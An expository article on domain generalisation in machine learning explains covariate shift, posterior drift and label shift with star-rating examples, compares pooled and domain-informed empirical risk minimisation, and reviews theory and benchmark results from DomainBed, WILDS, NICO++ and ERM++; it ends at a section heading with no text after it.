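# Covariate shift and posterior drift: when pooled training is hard to beat on unseen domains, and when domain information helps

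## Learning from several domains to predict on an unseen one

In domain generalisation, a learner has labelled examples from several related sources, called domains, and has to predict labels in a new domain that has none. The domains may be patients, hospitals, cameras, annotators or customers. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that training and test examples follow the same distribution. That assumption fails here because the test examples come from an unseen domain.

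Suppose an online shop wants to predict a review's star rating from its words, and it has the starred reviews of a thousand past customers. Two of them, Anna and Ben, each wrote "does the job, nothing special" about a kettle, but Anna gave it four stars and Ben gave it three. They differ this way consistently, so a four from Anna means about the same as a three from Ben. Then a customer whose ratings the shop has never seen writes the same sentence. From the words alone, the best guess is the rating most customers give when they write them. But if the shop also has twenty of her other reviews without the stars, or just her age and country, it may be able to work out whether she rates like Anna or like Ben.

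The shop can therefore merge everyone's reviews and train one classifier on the words alone, or on the words plus what the shop knows about the reviewer. Researchers have repeatedly found the words-only classifier hard to beat, even with methods designed for unseen domains. How surprising this is depends on how the domains differ.

### The sampling model

*Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf, 2013) defines a domain as a joint distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. Anna's domain covers both what she tends to write, $P(X)$, and how many stars she tends to give it, $P(Y|X)$. The *posterior*, $P(Y|X)$, is the probability of each label given the input.

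The domains themselves are random too. The model has four steps:

1. Draw $N$ source domains $d_1, \dots, d_N$ independently from a distribution $P_D$ over domains (the population of reviewers, say).
2. For each source domain, observe its metadata $m_i$: a profile, a short description, or a sample of unlabelled inputs.
3. Within domain $i$, draw $n_i$ labelled pairs $(x_{ij}, y_{ij})$ from that domain's joint distribution.
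4. At test time, draw a fresh domain from the same $P_D$, observe its metadata $m$ and its inputs, and predict the labels.

Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, credit this two-stage draw (first a task, then examples from the task) to work by Baxter in 1997 and 2000. They also note that some papers call a domain a "task" or "environment".

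Step 4 separates domain generalisation from *domain adaptation*. In adaptation, there is one fixed target, the learner has data from it during training, and the aim is a classifier for that target. In generalisation, the target is drawn at random after training has finished, and the aim is a low average error rate over such draws. The difference matters a lot in a clinic because, as Muandet and colleagues point out, adaptation means repeating the training for every new patient. A domain-informed classifier can still adjust to a new patient without retraining, because it takes the metadata as an input. Domain generalisation also differs from multi-task learning, which is concerned only with the domains already in the training set, and from transfer learning, which usually assumes at least a few labels from the new domain.

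Metadata matters because a domain's identity alone doesn't help a classifier predict on an unseen domain. A classifier that has learned that customer 417 is strict can't apply this to customer 1,001 without some description that old and new customers share.

One more assumption completes the model: $(X, Y)$ is independent of $M$ given $D$. Someone who already knows everything about how Anna writes and rates learns nothing further about this particular review from Anna's age. A customer's country fits the assumption. The price of the kettle does not, since it belongs to one review and not to the reviewer; it may well be useful, but its place is in $x$. The assumption leads directly to

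$$P(Y = y \mid x, m) = \sum_d P(Y = y \mid x, d)\, P(d \mid x, m).$$

In words: take the posterior of every domain that might have produced this review, and average them, with weights that reflect how likely each domain is given the text and the metadata. So metadata helps only as a clue to which domain one is in. Without $m$, the weights become $P(d \mid x)$, and the average runs over everybody who might have written those words. (The text is a clue as well. If only strict reviewers ever write "nothing special", the words already settle the matter and a profile adds little.)

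The sample size in this set-up has two parts, the number of domains and the number of examples in each, and people tend to forget the first. Scott (2019), in *Kernel Methods for Transfer Learning*, bounds the gap between training error and error on new domains for a classifier that takes the domain's input distribution as an input. One term of the bound shrinks as the number of examples per domain grows. Another shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of domains, however many examples each domain has. For instance, a million reviews by ten customers provide only ten examples of how a customer's profile relates to their rating habits. Going from 10 domains to 1,000 reduces $1/\sqrt{N}$ from about 0.32 to about 0.03.

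### The two training objectives

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing, from some class of functions, the one with the lowest average loss on the training examples. The loss $\ell$ is a penalty for a wrong or badly placed prediction. Pooled ERM chooses a function of the input alone:

$$\hat f_{\text{pool}} = \arg\min_{f} \; \underset{\text{domains } i}{\text{mean}} \;\; \underset{\text{examples } j}{\text{mean}} \; \ell\big(f(x_{ij}),\, y_{ij}\big).$$

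The inner mean runs over the $n_i$ examples of domain $i$, and the outer mean over the $N$ source domains.

Domain-informed ERM differs in one place, the argument of $f$:

$$\hat f_{\text{DI}} = \arg\min_{f} \; \underset{\text{domains } i}{\text{mean}} \;\; \underset{\text{examples } j}{\text{mean}} \; \ell\big(f(x_{ij}, m_i),\, y_{ij}\big).$$

Every example from domain $i$ carries the same $m_i$. When a new domain turns up, the classifier receives its $m$ along with each $x$.

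Both formulas average within each domain first and then across domains, as does the journal version of *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021). This gives every domain equal weight, whereas merging the files, which "pooling" usually suggests, gives more weight to domains with more data. Suppose one customer has 800 reviews, two others have 100 each, and all three use the kettle sentence in the same share of their reviews. The first customer means four stars by it and the other two mean three. In the merged file, 80% of the copies of the sentence are labeled four stars, so the classifier learns to predict four. With equal weight per customer, three stars has two thirds of the weight, so the classifier learns to predict three.

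Equal weighting is appropriate if a shop wants to predict well on the next *customer*, because customers are drawn from $P_D$; if it cares more about the next *review*, merging is appropriate, provided that prolific customers stay prolific. The two are equivalent when every domain contributes the same number of examples, which experimenters often ensure by subsampling. When domain sizes are very uneven, differences between methods can come partly from the weighting, which is unrelated to metadata.

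### Covariate shift, posterior drift and label shift

Domains can differ in several ways, and some matter more than others. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each review contains one of two phrases, "works fine" or "broke in a week", and that its label is either high (four or five stars) or low.

Under **covariate shift**, $P(X)$ changes between domains but $P(Y|X)$ does not. For example, if Anna buys good kettles and Ben buys bad ones, their reviews differ, but the same words go with the same marks. Under **posterior drift**, $P(Y|X)$ changes, so the same words go with different marks. Under **label shift**, the label proportions $P(Y)$ change, but $P(X|Y)$, the way people write given the mark, does not.

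The table gives an example of each, with Anna's figure first and Ben's second. In the label-shift row, Anna gives high marks in 80% of her reviews and Ben in 10% of his. Both use "works fine" in 90% of their high-mark reviews and 20% of their low-mark ones. The figures in that row follow from these rates by Bayes' rule.

| Kind of shift | Reviews with "works fine" | High mark after "works fine" | High mark after "broke in a week" |
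|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 80%, 30% | 90%, 90% | 10%, 10% |
| Posterior drift | 50%, 50% | 80%, 30% | 10%, 10% |
| Label shift | 76%, 27% | 95%, 33% | 33%, 1% |

In the covariate-shift row, the best guess after each phrase is the same for both reviewers, so knowing who wrote the review would not improve the guess. Yet overall, 74% of Anna's marks are high, compared with 34% of Ben's. Different label proportions therefore do not prove label shift, let alone posterior drift.

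In the posterior-drift row, the best guess after "works fine" is a high mark for Anna and a low mark for Ben, so no function of the words alone can be right about both. If Ben's probability of a high mark were 60% instead of 30%, his posterior would still differ from Anna's, but a high mark would be the best guess for both, and a classifier that outputs only labels would do just as well without knowing the author. The theorems about the value of domain information require the posterior to drift far enough to change the best label.

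Label shift changes both the input distribution and the posterior. In the table, only 10% of Ben's marks are high, which is low enough to flip the best guess after "works fine". If the share were 30%, the chance of a high mark after that phrase would be about 66%, and the best guess would not flip. Whether domain information can help under label shift therefore depends on the size of the shift. Cao, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains*, treat label shift as a problem to solve alongside other differences between domains. They name the entanglement of label shift with those differences as one reason why researchers have done little work on it.

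### Where the problem came from

Blanchard and two co-authors posed the problem in 2011, and as far as they know they were the first to do so. In their application, a flow cytometer measures physical and chemical attributes of individual cells in a patient's blood sample. A pathologist then picks out the cells of one type, such as lymphocytes (a kind of white blood cell relevant to leukaemia), by drawing lines and polygons by hand on a series of scatter plots. Each patient is a domain, each cell is an input, and the label says whether the cell is of the wanted type. The laboratory has labelled cells from many past patients and wants to use them to label a new patient's cells without the manual drawing.

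The pathologist looks at all of a patient's cells before deciding where the boundary runs. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011), in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, gave their classifier the same information. It took two inputs, the cell and the unlabelled sample of all the patient's cells, which in the notation above is $f(x, m)$ with the unlabelled sample as $m$. They built it with kernels, functions that measure similarity, here between samples as well as between cells. They stated that both $P(X)$ and $P(Y|X)$ could differ in the new patient. They also showed that if a domain's input distribution fully determines its posterior, the ideal classifier of this form matches, in almost every new domain, the best classifier that could be built with complete knowledge of that domain. An expert who can label cells just by looking at the unlabelled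 sample is relying on something like this condition.

The measured benefit was very small. With 10 patients for training and 25 for testing, Blanchard and colleagues reported a test error of 2.29%, against 2.32% for pooling, or three fewer mistakes per ten thousand cells. In a larger comparison in Scott's slides, which held out each of 35 patients in turn, the errors were 1.67% and 1.71%. The informed classifier did better on 26 of the 35 patients (p = 0.0025, signed-rank test), so the advantage looks real.

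Muandet and colleagues argued that a cell's type is a largely stable function of its chemical attributes, so mostly $P(X)$ varies from patient to patient. This is approximately covariate shift, under which the patient's other cells can't improve on an ideal pooled classifier, and that would explain the small gain. The share of lymphocytes did range from 10% to 40% across the 2011 patients, but covariate shift alone can produce such a range, as with Anna and Ben. The test errors are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it, because a method that used the metadata poorly would also show a small gain.

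Muandet and colleagues also moved the field in a different direction. They sought a transformation of the inputs that makes the domains more alike while preserving the relation between input and label, with the aim of finding features that carry over to any new domain. Much of the later work, most of it on images, kept this aim but dropped the second argument of the classifier. These methods may use domain labels heavily in training, to align features or to improve performance on the worst-performing domain, but at test time the classifier receives only $x$. Such methods are domain-blind, so they cannot give Anna and Ben different answers to the same sentence.

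*Domain Generalization: A Tale of Two ERMs* (Zhu et al., October 2025) compares pooled ERM with domain-informed ERM. It argues that pooled training has been hard to beat mainly because the datasets used have covariate shift, and that domain-informed ERM does better on datasets with posterior drift. The NeurIPS site lists the paper without naming a track or workshop, so the listing is weak evidence of how closely referees examined the proofs.

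A later version of the paper, published under a new title, attributes the strength of pooling to the existence of a single classifier that does well in every domain, rather than to covariate shift. This condition is weaker because the label probabilities may differ between domains as long as the best label is the same. Anna's and Ben's reviews, at 80% and 60%, satisfy this condition but not covariate shift.

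## Why one pooled classifier is enough when the best rule is shared

Since a words-only classifier has to treat Anna and Ben alike, the best it can do is to be right as often as possible over everybody who might have written a given sentence. Its average error rate on new domains, known as its *risk*, is

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\,\mathbb{E}_{X,Y \mid D}\,\mathbf{1}[f(X) \neq Y] = \mathbb{E}_{X}\big[1 - P(Y = f(X) \mid X)\big],$$

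where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The domain drops out on the right because $f$ doesn't depend on it. What remains is ordinary classification on a single distribution, that of the *average domain*: draw a reviewer at random, then one of their reviews. To minimise the risk, choose the likeliest label for each input separately:

$$f^*_{\text{pool}}(x) = \arg\max_k P(Y = k \mid x).$$

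This is the *Bayes classifier* of the average domain, and its error rate is the *Bayes risk*. More data or a better algorithm can bring a words-only classifier closer to that rate, but never below it.

The averaging gives more weight to people who use the phrase more. Under label shift, the probability of a high mark is 95% when Anna writes "works fine" and 33% when Ben does. Anna uses the phrase in 76% of her reviews and Ben in 27% of his, so about three quarters of its uses are hers. In the average domain, the probability of a high mark given the phrase is therefore 79%, above the midpoint of 64%.

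With metadata, the best classifier picks the likeliest label under $P(Y \mid x, m)$ instead. Averaging over the metadata gives back the pooled posterior:

$$P(Y = k \mid x) = \sum_m P(m \mid x)\, P(Y = k \mid x, m).$$

If the same label is the most probable for every value of $m$, it is also the most probable after averaging over $m$. The two classifiers then agree on every input and have the same Bayes risk, so metadata cannot lower the error rate.

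### A shared rule, or an input that reveals the domain

The simplest case is that of the covariate-shift example, in which both reviewers follow the same rule.

Metadata can also be redundant when the rules differ, provided that the input reveals the domain. For example, the caption "a pencil sketch" adds no information for a good image classifier, because the image already shows that it is a sketch. Or suppose that Anna writes reviews only in French and Ben only in English. Her "correct, sans plus" means four stars and his "does the job, nothing special" means three. They have different standards, but a classifier that sees only the words can be right about both because the language identifies the reviewer. In the formula, $P(d \mid x)$ is 1 for one reviewer and 0 for the other, and metadata doesn't change that.

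In both cases there is a *universal Bayes classifier*: a single function $f_u$ such that, for every domain $d$ and every input $x$ that can occur in it,

$$f_u(x) = \arg\max_k P(Y = k \mid x, d).$$

The revised version of *Domain Generalization* replaces covariate shift with the condition that the best label does not depend on the metadata. The first version only remarked that the term "covariate shift" could be stretched to cover such problems. The new condition fits the proof, which compares only the most probable labels. It also makes the claim about images easier to defend, because anyone sorting pictures into dogs and houses can see that one labelling works for both photographs and cartoons, whereas it would be hard to check that the label probabilities are identical across styles.

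When the inputs of two domains never overlap, the condition holds automatically. Covariate shift also holds formally, because the two posteriors share no input on which they could differ. A universal Bayes classifier can therefore exist even when the domains have nothing useful in common. If a third customer writes in Polish, we can tell from the language that she is new, but we can't learn from Anna's and Ben's reviews how her words correspond to star ratings.

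### Accuracy and log loss

Whether metadata is redundant also depends on how one scores the predictions. Under *log loss*, the classifier outputs a probability for each label, and the penalty is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the label that occurred. If the true label probabilities are $p$ and the classifier outputs $q$, the expected penalty is

$$H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable the label is, and the second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when $q = p$. So the best output is the true posterior given whatever information the classifier has. The expected penalty is then $H(Y \mid X)$ without metadata and $H(Y \mid X, M)$ with it. The gain is the difference,

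$$H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, M) = I(Y; M \mid X),$$

which is the *conditional mutual information* between label and metadata given the input. It is zero only if the metadata leaves every label probability unchanged. An unchanged first place is not enough.

Suppose that "works fine" is equally common in two equally likely domains, that it goes with a high mark 60% of the time in one and 90% in the other, and that the metadata identifies the domain. The best guess is a high mark in both domains, so the error rates are 40% and 10%, or 25% on average, with or without the metadata. Log loss does differ. The pooled classifier outputs 75% in both domains, and its expected penalty is $H(0.75) \approx 0.811$ bits. A classifier that uses the metadata outputs 60% or 90%, depending on the domain, and its expected penalty is the average of $H(0.6) \approx 0.971$ and $H(0.9) \approx 0.469$, or 0.720 bits.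 The metadata therefore reduces the expected penalty by about 0.09 bits per review without changing accuracy.

That saving could matter in practice, for example if the shop features a review only when the probability of a high mark exceeds 80%. The pooled classifier never selects a review with this phrase, while the informed classifier selects those from the 90% domain. No single rule makes the best decision in both domains at the 80% cut-off, even though one rule gives the best label in both. Researchers usually train classifiers on log loss but report accuracy, so metadata may reduce the log loss without changing the reported accuracy.

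Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, had already made the condition depend on the loss. Their "generalised covariate shift" requires that, for each input, one prediction be optimal in every domain where that input occurs. Under log loss, this is ordinary covariate shift. Under 0–1 loss, which counts mistakes, it requires only that the most likely label be the same across domains, which is also what a universal Bayes classifier requires. Under squared error, it requires that the conditional mean be the same across domains.

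### When the model is too simple for the shared rule

A Bayes risk is the error rate of the best possible classifier. A real model comes from a limited class of classifiers, and within that class metadata can help even when a universal Bayes classifier exists. *Domain Generalization* shows this with an example where each input is a single number. Domain 1 occurs with probability $p > 1/2$, its inputs are uniform on $[0, 2]$, and its labels are positive above 1. Domain 2 has inputs uniform on $[4, 6]$ and labels that are positive above 5.

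A linear classifier of $x$ has just one cut-off. At 1, it gets domain 1 right and predicts positive for all of domain 2, which is wrong half the time, so its overall error rate is $(1-p)/2$. At 5, it gets domain 2 right and predicts negative for all of domain 1, for an error rate of $p/2$. The best pooled linear classifier therefore has error $\min(p, 1-p)/2$. With $p = 0.7$, that is 15%, against 35% for the other cut-off. A linear classifier that also receives the domain number $m$ makes no mistakes, because

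$$f(x, m) = \mathrm{sign}(x - 4m + 3)$$

puts the cut-off at 1 when $m = 1$ and at 5 when $m = 2$.

A more flexible pooled classifier does not need the domain number. The cubic $(x-1)(x-3)(x-5)$ is negative below 1, positive from 1 to 3, negative from 3 to 5 and positive above 5, so its sign classifies both domains perfectly from $x$ alone. A quadratic changes sign at most twice, not the three times required, so its best error rate is still 15%.

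Proposition 2 in the revised paper generalises the example. It takes a sequence of pooled classes $\mathcal{G}_1, \mathcal{G}_2, \dots$ and informed classes $\mathcal{F}_1, \mathcal{F}_2, \dots$, such as larger and larger neural networks, and makes two assumptions:

- Every classifier in $\mathcal{G}_k$ has a counterpart in $\mathcal{F}_k$.
- The lowest risk in $\mathcal{G}_k$ approaches the pooled Bayes risk as $k$ grows.

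Then, if a universal Bayes classifier exists,

$$\inf_{g \in \mathcal{G}_k} R(g) \;\geq\; \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_k} R(f) \quad \text{for every } k,$$

and the two sides have the same limit. The proof is short. The right-hand side lies between the left-hand side and the informed Bayes risk. The informed Bayes risk equals the pooled one, and the left-hand side converges to that.

The paper states the first assumption slightly too weakly. It requires the counterpart to match the pooled classifier at only one fixed value of $m$, but the proof requires a match at every value, so the counterpart must ignore $m$. This is easy to fix, because a network meets the stronger requirement if its weights on the metadata can be set to zero. The paper's image experiments fit the proposition, since the gains from metadata were smaller for larger models.

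The proposition doesn't establish how fast the gap shrinks, and the gap needn't shrink steadily. In the threshold example, it is 15 points for a line, still 15 for a quadratic, and zero for a cubic. The proposition also doesn't cover the difficulty of finding the best member of a large class from limited data.

### Importance weighting

The best single cut-off in the threshold example depends on $p$, or where the inputs fall. So covariate shift can affect a model that is too simple for the true rule, even though the rule stays the same. If the training data are 70% from domain 1 and 30% from domain 2, ERM puts the cut-off at 1. If the test inputs are 20% from domain 1 and 80% from domain 2, that cut-off is wrong 40% of the time, whereas a cut-off at 5 would be wrong only 10%.

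The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed this problem in 2000. His remedy was to weight each training example by how much more common its input is in the test distribution:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[w(X)\,\ell(f(X), Y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big].$$

The equality holds under covariate shift, provided every test input could also have occurred in training. In the example, the weights are $0.2/0.7 \approx 0.29$ for domain 1 and $0.8/0.3 \approx 2.67$ for domain 2. With these weights, the training error is 40% for the cut-off at 1 and 10% for the cut-off at 5, the same as at test time, so weighted ERM chooses the cut-off at 5.

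Shimodaira showed that full weighting works best in large samples when the model is misspecified, meaning it cannot represent the true relation. When the model is correctly specified, unweighted training converges to the right answer, and weighting only makes the estimate noisier. For moderate sample sizes, he proposed raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1.

Importance weighting uses domain information, because computing $w(x)$ requires a sample of the new domain's inputs. If the new domain contains only inputs between 4 and 6, the weighted linear classifier puts its cut-off at 5, as the classifier that receives $m$ does, but the weighted classifier has to be retrained for every new domain.

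### What theorists have proved about pooled training

Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* that, in the worst case, other training methods have little room to find the pooled classifier from less data than ERM needs. They assume covariate shift, $N$ source domains drawn from the same population as the test domains, and $n$ examples from each source domain. They study the *excess risk*, the risk of the trained classifier minus that of the best classifier in the same class.

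For typical model classes, they bound the excess risk of ERM by a quantity of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{Nn}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

The $1/\sqrt{Nn}$ term reflects overfitting to particular reviews, and the $1/\sqrt{N}$ term, which also appears in Scott's bound, reflects overfitting to particular reviewers. Gouk and colleagues also derive a lower bound of the same order on the *minimax* excess risk, which is the excess risk of the best possible algorithm on the problem that is hardest for it. So no algorithm can have a better rate than ERM over all covariate-shift problems, though one might have a better constant.

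The lower bound comes from two extreme kinds of problem. In one, there is only one domain, so the learner faces ordinary classification with $Nn$ examples. In the other, every domain is a single point, like a reviewer who always writes the same sentence and gives the same mark. A thousand of her reviews provide no more information than one, so the learner effectively has $N$ examples. Real reviewers are more varied than this, so a specialised method could beat ERM on realistic problems without contradicting the theorem.

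Gouk and colleagues also examine what happens when the domains resemble one another, and again find no substantial room for improvement over ERM:

- **Similar domains.** If the distance between any two domains is at most $\sigma$, on a suitable measure, the excess risk of ERM is at most an ordinary overfitting term plus $\sigma$. Suppose that customers differ only in what they buy, from 60% kettles and 40% toasters to half of each. The total variation distance between them is then at most 0.1, so unseen customers add at most ten percentage points.
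- **Domains with the same possible inputs.** If no example is more than $\rho$ times as likely in one domain as in another, the $1/\sqrt{N}$ term disappears. Plenty of data from a single domain can then be enough, provided that the model class contains the true labelling function.

The single-domain result suits tasks with clear-cut labels better than star ratings, because its bound contains a term equal to $\rho - 1$ times the training error. When even the best rule makes mistakes, more data does not make this term vanish. With $\rho = 2$ and an unavoidable error rate of 10%, it stays near ten percentage points.

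The rates in the general result also hold under posterior drift, as long as the comparison is among classifiers of $x$ alone. The proof of the upper bound never uses covariate shift, and allowing more problems can only raise the lower bound. The result is a good reason to prefer pooled ERM to other domain-blind methods, but not to a classifier $f(x, m)$, which can beat the best classifier in the pooled class, as it does by 15 points in the threshold example.

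Proposition 2 is also in tension with the need to limit overfitting. A larger model class makes metadata less necessary, but it increases overfitting to the domains as well as to the examples. Gouk and colleagues therefore recommend simpler or more heavily regularised models for unseen domains than for familiar ones. But simple models are the ones that metadata can still help when the rule is shared.

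At a rate of $1/\sqrt{N}$, reducing excess error to 5% takes about 400 source domains, ignoring constants. *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* presents a related lower bound, in which the number of training domains any algorithm needs to come within $\varepsilon$ of the Bayes classifier's error grows at least polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$. On this account, specialised methods do no better than ERM because all of them have too few training domains.

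In *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) let an adversary choose the test distributions by reweighting the training domains, so test domains need not come from the same population as the source domains. An *interpolating* adversary might present a customer whose reviews are drawn 30% from Anna's distribution and 70% from Ben's. An *extrapolating* adversary can go beyond such mixtures, for instance to 1.2 times Anna's distribution minus 0.2 times Ben's, if the result is still a valid distribution. Rosenfeld et al. prove that ERM, or a version of it with added noise, is minimax-optimal in both cases. Both adversaries can only recombine the training domains, so the theorem does not cover a customer who writes in a new language.

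Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski also wrote *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), which people often cite as showing that ERM is hard to beat, although its result is of a different kind. The paper analyses a method that tries to use only those features whose relation to the label is the same in every domain. In its model, the input combines these stable features with others whose relation to the label varies, and the learner has unlimited data from each training domain. The aim is a low risk in the worst possible new domain, whereas Gouk and colleagues consider the average one.

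They show that when the relation between features and input is non-linear, a classifier can nearly satisfy the method's objective and still behave like the ERM solution on nearly all inputs from a sufficiently different domain. If the varying features reverse their relation to the label in that domain, the classifier's accuracy is close to zero. So the method fails to improve on ERM because both can fail badly. The label probabilities given the full input also change between domains in this model, so the theorem is not evidence for pooling under covariate shift.

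### Inputs that never occurred in training

Ruan and colleagues identify what is needed besides a shared rule. They consider a learner with unlimited data from one source domain, who trains a predictor on some *representation* of the input, such as the features a neural network computes. They assume discrete inputs, generalised covariate shift, and domains that all require the same set of predictions. For every predictor that is optimal on the source to be optimal on the target too, the representation must keep the information needed to predict the label, and it must take the same set of possible values in every domain. Without the second condition, some predictor will be optimal on the source but wrong on target inputs whose representations never occur there.

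They also prove that a learner who knows nothing about the target cannot avoid this. A constant representation discards the input. Under mild assumptions, for every target domain outside the source's range where a learned representation beats a constant one, there are many where it does worse.

The Bayes classifier avoids the problem because it is defined using the full distribution over domains, including those no learner has seen. Suppose we add a third domain to the threshold example, with inputs uniform on $[8, 10]$ and a cut-off at 9. The inputs still don't overlap, so there is still a universal Bayes classifier, and the Bayes risk is zero with or without metadata. But suppose the training data cover only domains 1 and 2. The cubic that was perfect on both predicts positive for everything above 5, so it gets half of the new domain wrong. The linear classifier with $m$ as an input has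 learned the boundary $x = 4m - 3$, which gives the correct cut-off of 9 for $m = 3$, so it makes no mistakes.

The informed classifier succeeds only because the third cut-off happens to continue the pattern of the other two. If that cut-off were 8.25, the informed classifier would misclassify 37.5% of the new inputs and the cubic only 12.5%.

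## Pooled training on the standard benchmarks

Most of the evidence that pooled training is hard to beat comes from image classification. By 2020, researchers had published results for more than thirty specialised methods, but they had used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings, so it was unclear how much of a reported gain came from the method itself. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight methods with pooled ERM under identical conditions, using a test suite called DomainBed.

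### DomainBed

DomainBed has seven datasets. In PACS, the domains are four styles of picture (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches), and the classifier has to recognise seven kinds of object or animal. Office-Home has 65 kinds of object, also in four styles, and DomainNet is a larger collection with six domains. VLCS combines four collections of ordinary photographs. Terra Incognita has photographs of wild animals from automatic cameras at four locations. Rotated MNIST and Colored MNIST are artificial variants of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In Rotated MNIST, the digits are rotated by six different angles. In Colored MNIST, they are coloured red or green, and the relation between colour and label changes from domain to domain.

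All eight specialised methods are domain-blind. DRO gives more weight to the domains with the largest errors. Others penalise differences between the domains' features in the training loss. CORAL, for example, compares the features' means and covariances, and MMD compares their distributions with a kernel-based distance.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all domains but one, measured accuracy on the hidden domain, and repeated this with each domain hidden in turn. For example, a PACS classifier might train on photographs, art and cartoons, then label sketches. For each method and hidden domain, they tried 20 random combinations of *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate that training does not adjust. They ran the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in all.

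Someone preparing for an unseen domain has no labels from it with which to choose among the 20 networks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore tried three selection rules:

1. Hold back a fifth of the data from each training domain, and choose the network that is most accurate on it.
2. Leave out each training domain in turn, choose the settings with the best average accuracy on the domains left out, and retrain on all of them.
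3. Choose the network that is most accurate on labelled data from the test domain. This "oracle" rule is not a valid way to evaluate a method, but it gives an idea of how much better selection could help.

The table shows average accuracy over the seven datasets.

| Selection rule | Pooled ERM | Best specialised method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data held back from training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) | 0.2 |
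| Training domains left out in turn | 63.8% | 64.7% (MMD) | 0.9 |
| Labels from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.4% (MMD) | 0.5 |

Picking the best of eight methods after seeing the scores favours the specialised methods, yet their lead is below one point under every rule. MMD's lead under the second and third rules comes entirely from Colored MNIST, and pooled ERM averages about 0.3 points higher than MMD on the other six datasets under both rules.

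Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz singled out Colored MNIST as the one dataset where the domain influences how images map to labels. They thought the domain probably carries no information about that mapping in the other six. This is already close to the idea that pooling does well because the domains share the same mapping.

Their pooled ERM also had a higher average accuracy than any earlier published method on four of the datasets, for example 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS. They suspected this was due to a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and careful tuning, and acknowledged that other methods might overtake ERM with the same improvements. The comparison in the table is fairer because every method in it had those improvements. A later version of the study tested 14 algorithms and again found none that beat ERM by more than one percentage point.

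Pooled ERM had low accuracy on some of these datasets. Under the first rule, it scored 47.2% on Terra Incognita and 41.2% on DomainNet, and the specialised methods scored about the same or lower.

### WILDS and NICO++

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects datasets with shifts that occur in practice. They include medical images, satellite images and text, such as Amazon reviews with their star ratings. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), formerly titled *A Tale of Two ERMs*, cites WILDS and its 2022 extension by Sagawa and colleagues as further benchmarks on which pooled training was hard to beat.

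Camelyon17, one of the WILDS datasets, contains 455,954 small images of tissue slides from five hospitals. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) tested pooled ERM and 15 other methods on it. Pooled ERM labelled 94.7% of the test images correctly, and the other methods scored between 91.2% and 95.5%.

Specialised methods did somewhat better on NICO++, a dataset of about 232,000 photographs of 80 kinds of object, including animals, plants and vehicles. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) created the dataset and grouped the photographs by setting, such as grass, water or dim light. They trained models on six settings and tested them on four others. Pooled ERM averaged 77.6% on one split and 79.1% on another, while CORAL averaged 79.2% and 80.6% on the same splits.

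CORAL's gain of about 1.5 points is unlikely to be noise, since pooled ERM's results on NICO++ varied by only about 0.1 points between random seeds. DomainBed's one-point limit therefore does not hold everywhere. Both methods still scored well below a network trained on images from the test settings, which reached about 86%.

### A stronger pooled baseline

The networks in these comparisons mostly begin with weights learned on a large general dataset (*pretraining*) and then train on the source domains (*fine-tuning*). Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, kept the pooled objective but tuned parts of this procedure that DomainBed had left fixed:

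- **Training length.** They trained until accuracy on held-back source data stopped improving, and then retrained on all the source data, including the part they had held back.
- **Starting weights.** They compared several pretrained versions of the same network instead of accepting the usual one.
- **Regularisation.** They averaged the network's weights over the course of training and trained the new final layer by itself first. Both steps keep the network closer to its pretrained state.

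On the five DomainBed datasets other than the two MNIST variants, these changes raised the average accuracy of ResNet-50, the network DomainBed used, from 64.2% to 68.9%. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 68.1%. Removing the weight averaging lowered the average by 3.0 points, going back to the usual starting weights lowered it by 1.3, and leaving out the held-back data lowered it by 1.2. The other changes each accounted for about half a point or less.

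By then, several methods clearly beat ERM as DomainBed had run it. SWAD gained 2.7 points and DIWA 3.8, both by averaging weights. MIRO gained 1.7 by preserving information from the pretrained network's features. CORAL, which compares domains, gained only 0.3 in the same table. The larger gains therefore came from better fine-tuning, which does not require knowing which domain an example came from. Much of the advantage disappeared against the stronger baseline, ERM++, which improved by only 0.5 points when MIRO was added.

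The effect was larger for ViT-B, a bigger network with a different design. Plain ERM averaged 61.1% with it, and ERM++ averaged 78.6%. With different starting weights for this network, the average ranged from 65.3% for weights trained on ImageNet, a labelled photograph collection, to 78.6% for DINOv2 weights, which were trained on 142 million images. The averages of DomainBed's nine methods differed by less than two points under the first selection rule, so the choice of pretrained weights can matter far more than the choice of domain generalisation method.

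### Does a shared rule explain the results?

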